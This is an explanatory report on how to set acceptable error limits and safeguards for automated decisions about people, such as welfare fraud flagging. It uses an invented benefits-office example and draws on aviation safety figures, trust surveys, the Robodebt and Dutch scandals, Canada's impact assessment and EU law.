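# Setting acceptable limits on AI decisions about people when no benchmark exists

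## What a limit on an automated decision is, and why benchmarks are missing

A limit on an automated decision is a rule about when software may decide something about a person, how often it may get such decisions wrong, or what has to happen before and after it decides. Public bodies and companies use software to choose whose benefit claim to investigate, whom to interview for a job, whom to lend to and whom to treat first. In some branches of engineering, a regulator can hold a system to a benchmark, meaning an agreed measure with an agreed passing level. Most decisions about people have no such benchmark. An organisation can still measure the system against a comparator, meaning another way of making the decision, such as current caseworkers, a simple rule or random selection. But this shows only whether the system does better or worse than the comparator, and both may be bad.

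### Automated and assisted decisions

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes with no human meaningfully involved. In an assisted decision, a person decides after seeing a score, ranking or recommendation from the system.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, sets out what "meaningful" human involvement requires. A person has to look at the case before the decision takes effect, understand the system's logic and limits, take account of the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result. Spot checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the cases that go unchecked. Human involvement in designing the system doesn't count either. A caseworker who approves every recommendation without reading it is therefore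 not meaningfully involved in the decisions.

An insurer that calculates a customer's risk score is profiling that customer, in the ICO's terms. If it then uses the score to set the premium with no meaningful human involvement, it has made an automated decision.

Canada's federal rules reach further. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers both full and partial automation, and partial automation includes a system that only gives an officer a score or a summary. The guide also lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an example of an administrative decision. So if a fraud tool's flag opens an investigation with nobody reading the file first, an automated decision has already been made, even if a person later decides whether to stop the payments.

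The simplest tools apply fixed rules. If a regulation sets a minimum age of 18 and a program turns away anyone younger, whoever wrote the regulation made the judgement, and the Government of Canada's directive does not cover the program. Other rules come from officials' own experience, such as "flag anyone who has moved house three times in a year", and these are guesses about people, however short the code. Statistical models fitted to past cases give each new case a score, such as the estimated probability that a transaction is fraudulent. Language models may produce no number. An officer may read a generated summary of an applicant's file or ask a chatbot what to do, and the Canadian directive covers both. An omission from a summary can lead to a rejection just as a high score can, but omissions are much harder to count.

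### An invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 applications, of which 1,000 need investigation. A tool scores each application and flags the 1,600 that score above a cut-off. The figures are invented, so every cell of the table is known.

| | Needs investigation | Does not need investigation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 (correct flags) | 900 (false positives) | 1,600 |
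| Not flagged | 300 (false negatives) | 8,100 (correctly left alone) | 8,400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that actually have the feature the tool looks for, here 1,000 in 10,000, or 10%. A false positive is a case the tool flags wrongly, and a false negative is a case with the feature that the tool fails to flag.

These counts give quite different error rates depending on what they are divided by. The tool wrongly flags 10% of the sound applications (900 of 9,000), but 56% of its flags are wrong (900 of 1,600). It misses 30% of the cases it should find. Its overall accuracy is 88%, while a tool that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate.

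The 44% depends on the base rate as much as on the tool. If only 200 of the 10,000 applications needed investigation, and the tool still caught 70% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, it would raise 140 correct flags and 980 wrong ones, so one flag in eight would be right.

A real case resembles the invented one. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used an algorithm to pick out housing benefit claims for review. According to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), an account by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch of its own investigation, the department justified the full rollout with a pilot in which two-thirds of "high risk" cases involved the wrong amount of benefit. But over three years of use, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate and more than 200,000 people wrongly faced investigation, according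 to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024).

That fall could mean that the tool got worse, or that the tool is unchanged and fewer of the claims it checks are wrong. With the invented tool's error rates, two in three flags are right when 22% of claims are wrong, and one in three when just under 7% are. Someone who knows only the share of right flags cannot tell which explanation is correct.

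### The kinds of limit

The bluntest limit is a ban, which can cover a whole use or only some versions of it. The ICO explains that UK law prohibits automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and use special category data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is that the person gives explicit consent. The second is that the decision meets a condition of substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law.

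A cut-off score is a setting inside the tool that determines whom it flags, but it doesn't guarantee how many of those flags are right. Lowering it in the benefits office would catch some of the 300 missed cases, but would also flag some of the 8,100 people whom the tool does not flag now. Raising it would have the opposite effect.

An error limit does address that. It is the highest rate of a stated error that the rules allow before the office has to change or stop the system. Whether a system passes can depend on which error the rule-maker chooses, even when each choice sounds reasonable. The invented tool passes a rule that it may flag at most 10% of sound applications. It fails a rule that at least half of its flags must be right, and another that it may miss at most a quarter of the cases that need investigation.

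A limit on differences between groups restricts how much such rates can vary by, say, age or nationality. Suppose 3,000 of the 9,000 sound applications come from people under 30, and the tool wrongly flags 450 of them. The other 450 wrong flags are among the 6,000 sound applications from older people. The rate is then 15% for younger applicants and 7.5% for older ones, a difference that can't be seen in the overall rate of 10%.

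Procedural duties govern how an organisation reaches and defends its decisions. One is human review, in which a person with the information, time and power to change the outcome examines the case. Another is independent audit, in which a body that neither built nor uses the system examines it. The Government of Canada requires its departments to assess a system's impact, be open about it, ensure its quality, offer recourse and report publicly. These duties set no numerical limits, so an office could meet all of them and still send out 900 wrong flags.

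### The aviation figure

Civil aviation has numerical limits of the kind the benefits office lacks. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the systems of large airplanes, gives limits for "failure conditions", roughly the ways equipment can fail and the effects on the flight. A failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane, should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. Flight controls are the usual example of a function under this limit. Higher probabilities are allowed for less serious harm: about one in ten million for failures that could seriously injure or kill a few people, one in 100,000 for those that cause physical distress and possibly injuries, and one in a thousand for those that cause only discomfort.

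The origin of the figure is fairly rough. In the 1960s, British regulators working on the certification of Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems, and reasoned that such hazards should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check it against that total proved impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

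10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, describes this threshold as the outcome of decades of expert deliberation and public commitment. That is a fair account of why it has lasted, but according to the FAA's history, it began as an estimate, a rough fraction and an assumption. The FAA also doesn't treat the number as sufficient. As a rule, no single fault may be able to bring the airplane down, however improbable the fault, and a design that meets the figure still falls short if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The agency has kept the values because airplanes designed under them and the fail-safe rules have had an acceptable record in service.

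A target of one in a billion would make no sense for a benefits tool, because it counts failures per flight hour rather than per application, and the harm of a wrong flag differs from the harm of a crash. But the aviation approach would be worth borrowing, in which a regulator names a failure, grades its severity and attaches a number to it.

### Why decisions about people have no such figure

People agree more readily on whether a crash happened than on whether an application "needs investigation". Someone has to decide whether the 1,000 include an application that overstates the rent by £5 a week, or one where the office itself made the mistake. In its pilot, the DWP counted a case as a hit if the claimant was receiving the wrong amount, whether through fraud or an honest mistake. Ground truth, the correct answer for a case, exists here only once someone has settled the definition, and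 a different definition moves people from one column of the table to the other. In hiring, ground truth may not exist at all, because two competent managers can disagree about the best candidate without any later fact proving either of them wrong.

Even with an agreed definition, a real office would see only part of the table. It investigates the 1,600 flagged applications and finds that 700 needed it. Unless it also investigates a sample of the 8,400 unflagged applications, it cannot estimate the number of misses (300 here), the base rate, or the 10% and 30% error rates. The DWP figures above also cover only flagged claims. Some outcomes take years to appear, and some never appear because the decision prevents them, as when an employer rejects an applicant who would have done well.

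People also weigh the two errors differently. Choosing acceptable error rates is a value judgement, and *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* makes this point about government systems. If a missed case does three times the harm of a wrong flag, the 300 misses in the benefits office do as much harm in total as the 900 wrong flags. At ten times the harm, the misses do more, and at equal harm, the wrong flags do. The table can't settle the ratio, and a claimant who lives on the benefit is unlikely to choose the same one as a minister who has to answer for fraud losses. The operator's losses are the easiest to count. Big Brother Watch put the money spent on pointless housing benefit checks at about £4.4 million, or about £22 for each of the 200,000 people wrongly flagged, if both figures cover the same period. That sum doesn't include any harm the reviews did to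 claimants.

The British regulators of the 1960s could start from an estimate of how often aircraft had severe accidents, but operators of decision systems rarely publish comparable figures. The DWP had cited its pilot to support the rollout, but the later, much worse results became public because campaigners obtained them under freedom of information law. Without error records from many offices, counted in the same way, nobody can do the kind of division that produced the aviation figure.

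Language models add another difficulty because a good result on a fixed set of test questions may not hold when the wording changes. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes in phrasing switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent. Those rates may not apply to decisions about benefits or jobs, but an office that relies on generated summaries would still have to check whether the order of the documents in a file changes the summary the officer reads.

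The law has not set a number either. Acceptable risk is the risk that remains after protective measures and that someone with the authority to do so has agreed to accept. Levy and Perl reviewed the EU's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, China's sectoral rules and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. They conclude that no major framework states acceptable risk in measurable terms or provides a technical method for verifying that a system stays within it. They say the frameworks rely instead on evidence of process, such as oversight logs and appointed officers. Levy and Perl propose their own statistical test to fill this gap, so they have an interest in finding one, and their review is short and covers only a few texts. A single measurable threshold in any of those frameworks would refute their conclusion. A particular agency may still have set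 a figure for its own use.

Levy and Perl think engineers can measure a failure rate, but a public authority should decide what rate is tolerable, much as a speed limit reflects a judgement about how many accidents a society will accept in exchange for mobility. Their example is a car's automatic emergency braking, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ borrowed from aviation. Errors are easy to identify in that case because a pedestrian either was in the road or was not. To set a limit for the benefits office, an authority would first have to say which of the 10,000 applications the tool should have flagged.

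## Why people have reason to distrust decisions they cannot check

When the benefits office flags a claimant, she usually learns little more than that she is under investigation. She doesn't know how many flags turn out to be wrong, and nobody shows her how the tool arrived at her score. She may trust the office anyway, as people trust many things they don't understand. Whether that trust is justified depends on what evidence she has.

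### Two grounds for trust

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) draws on earlier research to define trust simply as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whose intentions are uncertain. Someone is trustworthy if they deserve that trust. People can trust a bad system or distrust a good one, so trust is justified only when it matches how trustworthy the system is.

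A person needs evidence to judge how far to trust a decision. One kind is a published record of how often decisions were wrong, based on comparing many of them with the correct answers. The other is a set of reasons that the person can check. If a benefits office refuses a claim because the applicant's savings exceed a limit, she can look up the limit and check her bank statement without needing any statistics.

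Medicine relies heavily on track records. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients still have good reason to take both, because experience and trials have shown what the drugs do. Plausible explanations have been a less reliable guide. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that they were wrong. If tests show that an opaque diagnostic tool is more accurate than the alternatives, choosing a simpler tool that doctors can explain will lead to more missed diagnoses.

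A model's good record is evidence only about the task it was tested on. A neural network built to predict which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. A defender of the network could reply that its predictions were sound and that testing the actual decision, whom to admit, would have exposed the problem.

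Applied to decisions about people, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person is justified in trusting a system's decisions only if the system has a tested record or gives reasons that can be examined.
2. Some systems have no benchmark, and their operators publish no error rates, so there is no record to go by.
3. Some of the same systems give no explanation that the person affected could check.
4. Nobody is justified in trusting the decisions of a system that lacks both.

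The conclusion is only that claimants have no justification for trusting the tool. This is not evidence that the tool is bad, and it could be excellent. The second step also requires both of its conditions to hold, because an office without a benchmark could still give claimants part of a record by publishing a comparison of the tool with its caseworkers.

The first step is easier to challenge, because most airline passengers have never seen a safety record or an engineering drawing and rely on a regulator that has. That seems a perfectly good way to trust something, but it still depends on the same two grounds, since someone in the chain must have examined the record or the reasons. If the regulator has nothing to check the system against, its approval gives passengers or claimants little to rely on.

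### Human decisions often lack both

A more serious reply is that people don't meet this standard either. Few benefits offices know how often their caseworkers are wrong. Caseworkers can give reasons, but people often make up reasons afterwards, and several explanations may fit the same decision. A doctor's judgement about an unusual patient draws on associations that nobody else can inspect. If a claimant should distrust the tool because it has no track record and gives no reasons, she should also distrust many of the officials it would replace.

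The argument against trusting unchecked decisions seems to apply to caseworkers too, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to defend them. But that doesn't give the claimant a reason to trust the tool. The obvious remedy is to test both, and software is often easier to test. In an afternoon, the office can run its tool over old files, change the nationality on each one, and see whether the scores change. The same test is harder to run on a caseworker, who would notice the repeated files.

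The caseworker still has some advantages over the tool. If he misreads a date, the claimant can point this out and he can correct it on the spot. His colleagues also don't share all of his mistakes. If one of ten caseworkers wrongly believes that a certain kind of payslip is suspicious, the mistake affects only the applications he handles, about 1,000 of the 10,000, while the same mistake in the tool would affect all of them. However, if each caseworker has a private theory about what is suspicious, their decisions will be inconsistent in ways that may never come to light.

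The comparison with medicine also overlooks a difference in interests. A patient and her doctor normally want the same result, but the benefits office wants to recover money and the claimant wants to keep money she is entitled to. A tested record of how many overpayments the tool catches would reassure the office but give her almost no reason to trust the tool. She also has information about her own case that the tool lacks. If she has filled in the form correctly, knowing that 44% of flags are right doesn't help her. She needs to see the reason for the flag to dispute it.

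### What surveys of trust measure

In the largest recent survey, Melbourne Business School researchers worked with the accounting firm KPMG to ask more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about AI in general between November 2024 and January 2025. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that more than half were unwilling to trust AI. According to The New Times' article on the survey, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 46% were willing to trust AI and 70% thought regulation was needed.

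Some people evidently rely on AI systems that they wouldn't say they trust. In the same survey, 66% used AI regularly and 66% relied on its output without evaluating whether it was accurate. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half felt they didn't understand AI, or when and how it is used.

"AI systems" can mean anything from a translation app to a fraud score, so we can't use the 46% to judge what people think of either. Laux and colleagues make the same criticism of trust surveys in general. One survey they cite asked people whether they agreed with "I trust the AI science community to do what is right", without specifying which scientists or what they were doing.

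*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, describes a 2020 German experiment in which people regarded decisions by AI alone as illegitimate, and thought better of AI that supported a human decision-maker. In another study in the review, more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but didn't make people more willing to use the system again. In a 2020 survey covering 142 countries, 47% of business and government executives, who are more likely to buy an AI decision-making system than to be investigated by one, were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers.

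### Claimants and non-claimants

In three surveys reported in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the US and UK how many extra false rejections they would accept in return for a quicker welfare decision. A false rejection is the refusal of someone who is entitled to the benefit. The researchers separated people who claim benefits from those who don't.

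| | First US survey | UK survey | Second US survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2022 | September 2022 | December 2024 |
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Choice offered | Public servant or AI program | Public servant or AI program | One AI program or another |
| Speed gain | 1 to 6 weeks off an 8-week wait | 0 to 3 weeks off a 4-week wait | 0 to 50% off 40 working days |
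| Added false rejections | 5% to 30% more | 0 to 20% more | 0 to 50% more, from a base of 30% |

In the first two surveys, each participant saw every combination of speed and error and rated who should handle the application, from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Dong and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to answer from their own position and the rest to answer as if they belonged to the other group.

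On average, people in the first US survey would accept 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved, and people in the UK would accept 5. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the US and 5.7 in the UK, although the gap almost disappeared for some combinations and reached 12.8 points for one. The average difference is modest on a 100-point scale, but the overall average from a representative sample would mostly hide it. Claimants made up about a fifth of the first survey, so its overall average is roughly 4.7 points from the claimants' average and 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average.

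Non-claimants in the US overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide by 6.4 points. The actual difference between the two groups was 5.9 points, so non-claimants were in effect guessing that claimants felt as they did. In the UK, participants earned a small bonus for each guess within five points of the other group's average, but non-claimants' guesses were still 4.2 points too high. Having claimed other benefits, knowing a claimant or expecting to become one made no detectable difference.

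Claimants did better in the UK, where their guesses about non-claimants were off by 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from zero. In the US their guesses were 4.8 points too low, not much better than the non-claimants' error, and came from only about 95 people. So the evidence that claimants understand the other side better comes mainly from the UK.

Some participants in the UK survey were also told that claimants could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the study, describes the right of appeal as slightly increasing trust. The estimate was slightly positive, but the data are also consistent with no effect. This result does not show that appeals don't matter to claimants, because being told about a hypothetical appeal is very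 different from winning one.

In the second US survey, claimants gave errors about 9% less weight than non-claimants did, and gave speed about half as much weight. Claimants' objection to AI therefore doesn't seem to come from having more to lose from mistakes, although speed, the main selling point of automation, appealed to them less. Both options in the survey were AI programs, so it couldn't measure a dislike of AI as such. Dong and colleagues suspect that claimants care about something that non-claimants fail to recognise, but their data don't identify what it is.

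There are good reasons not to base policy on the exact exchange rates. "5% more false rejections" could mean five more in every hundred decisions or a twentieth more than before. The second US survey removed this ambiguity by defining 10% more as a rise from 30% to 33%. The participants came from an online panel and judged imaginary programs, and the first two surveys took place before the release of ChatGPT. The gap between the groups is better supported, since it appeared in both countries.

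One result suggests that the two-grounds argument doesn't fully explain why people distrust AI. When the UK survey described a program that was exactly as quick and accurate as a public servant, the average answer was 45.4, slightly on the human side of 50, the point of indifference.

### Is the distrust a bias?

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this sort of preference "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people could stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. Participants who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. Choosing the human then went against the record they had seen, which is an error if the aim is to earn the bonus.

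In other experiments, however, people gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from humans, including experts. Laux and colleagues describe this work by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, which covered forecasts of world events and of criminal reoffending. People also gave an expert more weight if he had consulted an algorithm. Yet when Yalcin and colleagues asked US residents about judges, people trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were more willing to bring a case before them, though they accepted that an algorithm might be quicker and cheaper. A Japanese study by Aoki suggests that trust depends on the task. People trusted a government chatbot less on parental support than on sorting rubbish. Laux and colleagues find no conclusive evidence of a general aversion to algorithms, and they warn that none of these results can be generalised.

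An experimenter can call distrust a bias only if the experimenter knows which adviser is better and the participant had a fair chance of knowing it too. Dietvorst's participants had that chance, which a benefit claimant normally lacks.

Suppose the office's caseworkers wrongly investigate 12% of sound applications, and everyone knows it. The tool's true rate is 10%, but only the office has seen the test results. A claimant thinks the tool's rate is equally likely to be 10% or 20%, so her best estimate is 15%, and she prefers the caseworker. She has chosen the worse option, but she reasoned correctly from what she knew. The office could change her mind by publishing the results, provided she had reason to believe them. If she still preferred the caseworker then, she would need another reason, such as being able to argue with him.

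Someone who gives extra weight to a forecast because a computer produced it, without knowing how accurate the computer is, has no better justification than someone who rejects it outright. In the experiment with judges, it is harder to tell whether trust or distrust was justified, because there is seldom an agreed measure of which judge ruled correctly.

### What experience has taught the public

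People who haven't seen a system's error rate can still judge it by what happened with earlier systems. The best-known Australian example is Robodebt, a scheme from the later 2010s that was meant to find overpaid welfare. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Someone might have earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months unemployed, claiming benefits and truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gives her A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden that amount in each fortnight on benefits.

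A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found in its 2023 report that the scheme's averaging didn't comply with the income rules in the country's Social Security Act. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it from about 381,000 of them.

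Robodebt relied on division by 26, not on a black box in the technical sense, and anyone who knew the method could have found the flaw with a pencil. People who received the letters generally didn't know it, and the government defended the debts for years. Official publicity gave them little help in checking the debts. Dong and colleagues quote a government annual report for 2019–2020 that promotes the agency's speed in processing 1.3 million claims in 55 days, a volume that would normally take two and a half years.

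In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration, which also pays childcare benefit, wrongly treated many thousands of parents as fraudsters. Small paperwork errors could lead to a demand to repay a whole year's benefit. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration's systems still held the dual nationality of 1.4 million people in 2018, long after it should have deleted the data. It also found that an automated system for picking out risky applications had used whether the applicant was Dutch as an indicator. The authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

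These two cases show that an agency can run a harmful system for years while assuring people that it is sound, so an assurance without figures is weak evidence. They don't show how often government systems fail. Newspapers cover scandals, and tools that work well don't prompt inquiries, so the public probably hears about a worse selection of systems than is typical. The Dutch case is also a poor guide to what software does without human involvement, because officials did much of the harm.

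For better evidence, people would first need to be able to find out that a system exists. In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the country's freedom of information regulator, checked whether they could. Its January 2026 report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, covers 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. The reviewers searched each agency's website as an ordinary member of the public might.

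Four of the 23 agencies, or 17%, disclosed that they used automated decisions. Nine mentioned the subject without confirming that they used them, ten didn't mention it, and none had published a policy. The agencies had authority to automate decisions but may not all have done so. OAIC found outside evidence of use at only two more agencies, so four of the six known or likely users had disclosed it. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the other 17 used automated decisions. Because the reviewers didn't ask the agencies, the rate of disclosure among users could be anywhere from four in six to four in 23.

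IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, a trade press account of the review, names Services Australia, the agency responsible for welfare payments, among the four. Services Australia now has a web page describing three types of automation it uses. Another agency denied in a published statement that it used AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could still be true if a fee calculator doesn't count as AI, but someone reading it would be unlikely to guess that the calculator existed.

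### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Laux and colleagues argue that a system isn't trustworthy just because experts have reviewed it and judged its risk acceptable. They criticise the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, which aimed to encourage the use of AI by making it trustworthy but, they say, treated "trustworthy" as if it meant "acceptably risky". Under the proposal, high-risk systems had to pass an assessment before going on the market, and any residual risk had to be acceptable. In many cases the developer could make that judgement itself.

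Suppose a panel of experts decides that 900 wrong flags are acceptable if a tool also produces 700 correct ones. The panel may have the statistics right, but it has still made a value judgement on behalf of honest claimants. A claimant also has to consider who sat on the panel and what they stood to gain. If wrong flags rise to 2,000 the following year, the panel's approval will be out of date. Laux and colleagues therefore think an institution has to maintain trustworthiness through repeated checks and by answering for its errors, and they doubt that anyone can certify it once before a system goes on sale.

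Groups that institutions have treated badly may reasonably doubt credentials that satisfy everyone else. The philosopher Naomi Scheman calls this "rational distrust of the apparently trustworthy". For example, a parent whom the Dutch tax administration had singled out because of her nationality would have little reason to be reassured by a certificate from another part of the same state.

The case for leaving the judgement to experts is that most people can't assess a statistical model and may misjudge its costs and benefits. Laux and colleagues accept that this gap in knowledge exists. They think it calls for independent bodies that can check systems on the public's behalf, but they worry about the bodies in the proposal because developers could choose their own assessor and would pay its fee. They also don't promise that openness will make people more trusting. When Britain began to publish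 annual reports on animal experiments, the main effect seems to have been greater mistrust of scientists. Conversely, a human overseer who changes nothing might lead people to trust a system more than they should.

Their criticism concerns the proposal, which differs from the law the EU passed. *Beyond trustworthy AI* notes that the final Act still promotes "trustworthy" AI but sets no explicit policy goal for human trust. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* takes a more favourable view, in which certificates and the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, act as proxies for people who can't inspect a system themselves, and regulators oversee how developers obtain them. Airline passengers already rely on proxies like these, and claimants could too if the assessors had an error limit to apply. Levy and Perl found no measurable limit in the Act, so a claimant could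 infer from a CE mark on the benefits tool that somebody had completed the procedure, but not how many honest applicants the tool would flag.

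## Deciding whether a decision should be automated at all

By the time an assessor certifies the benefits tool, the office has already built or bought it. The office could have asked earlier whether software should pick out claimants for investigation at all. Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch complain that too many leaders skip this question and go straight to how they will introduce AI, in *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo to American state governments.

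The office can decide separately for each task whether to automate it. It could let software check that each form is complete and still have caseworkers choose whom to investigate.

### What to ask before building anything

Whether to automate a decision depends largely on what a wrong decision does to someone and whether it can be undone. If a flag leads only to a letter asking for a payslip, the 900 wrong flags take up some of 900 honest people's time and cause them some worry. If a flag stops payments, some of those people may fall behind on their rent, and repaying the money three months later won't bring back a lost tenancy. The office could therefore make automation much easier to defend by changing what follows a flag, without changing the tool.

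The law may also call for judgement about the individual. A program can check whether a claimant's savings are below a limit, but whoever decides whether the claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment needs to hear the reason. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, Britain's House of Lords held that a public body with a discretion may adopt a policy, provided it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A form with fixed boxes gives people no place to say anything its designers didn't foresee.

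Another consideration is whether anyone can know the answer when the decision is due. An application that overstates the rent is already wrong when it arrives, and an investigator can check the lease. But whether a claimant will find work within a year depends on events that haven't happened yet.

Finally, some automated decisions are harder to avoid or reverse than others. A shopper who dislikes a website's recommendations can ignore them, but a benefits claimant can't take her claim to a different agency. If she needs the money to eat, her consent to an automated assessment means little. An appeal helps only if she knows there is a decision to appeal and can get it reversed before it harms her.

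### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government scores the answers to questions like these. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into use. This questionnaire places the system at one of four levels, and the department's duties increase with the level. The duties below come from the directive's 2023 version.

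| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Typical effects | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible, short-term | Hard to reverse, ongoing | Irreversible, perpetual |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
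| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials among the June 2025 amendments to the directive, so the approval row is the most likely to be out of date.

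The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current questionnaire, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, which is what the department has done to manage those risks, such as holding consultations, keeping audit trails and assessing privacy. The last column below gives invented total scores for the benefits office's answers about its tool.

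| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Benefits tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 24 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 93 |

The tool scores 93 out of 169, or 55%, which puts it at Level III. But a department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score. The office earned 62 of the 77 points, so its score falls to 79, or 47%, and the tool drops to Level II. With 61 points, the tool would have stayed at Level III, where the 2023 duties, unlike those at Level II, require a person to make the final decision.

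Under the questionnaire's instructions, departments should choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but not for questions about risk, where a department that has never looked into a problem could score lower than one that looked and found it.

Under the 2023 directive, no score leads to a ban. Even a system with all 169 points would be at Level IV, where the Treasury Board could refuse to approve it but wouldn't have to. The directive's clearest limit on automation starts at Level III, where, unlike at Level II, software can't make a decision without a person.

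Departments have to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, so they get the first result while they can still drop the project at little cost. They also have to publish the final results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool in its Employment Insurance programme used an earlier version of the questionnaire and rated the tool at Level II. The tool prioritises claims where a recalculation is most likely to change the benefit. The department gave an existing backlog as its reason for automating, but a backlog doesn't explain why the decision is suited to software.

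### Prohibitions in EU law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI however accurate the system is. One is social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, when the rating leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to the behaviour. A benefits tool that lowered people's scores for their social media posts would risk breaking this rule, while one that compared the rent on a form with the rent on the lease would not.

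The same article bans AI that predicts, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans are narrow, and most systems for hiring, lending and welfare remain legal under the Act, subject to other duties.

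Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to far more decisions. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests
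- the person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data. Britain, by contrast, has kept its prohibition only for decisions that use such data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a loophole in the word "solely", which seemed to let companies escape the rule by having one calculate a score and another act on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it made no decisions, because the bank chose whether to lend.

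The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank that made the decision didn't have the information, and SCHUFA, which did, would have had no duty to explain a decision.

The same reasoning could apply to a contractor that supplies scores to a benefits office in the EU. If officers stop payments to nearly everyone above the cut-off, the scoring may count as the decision even though an officer signs each letter. The Court didn't say how closely decisions have to follow a score for this to happen. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. An office whose staff regularly rejected the tool's flags would have a better defence.

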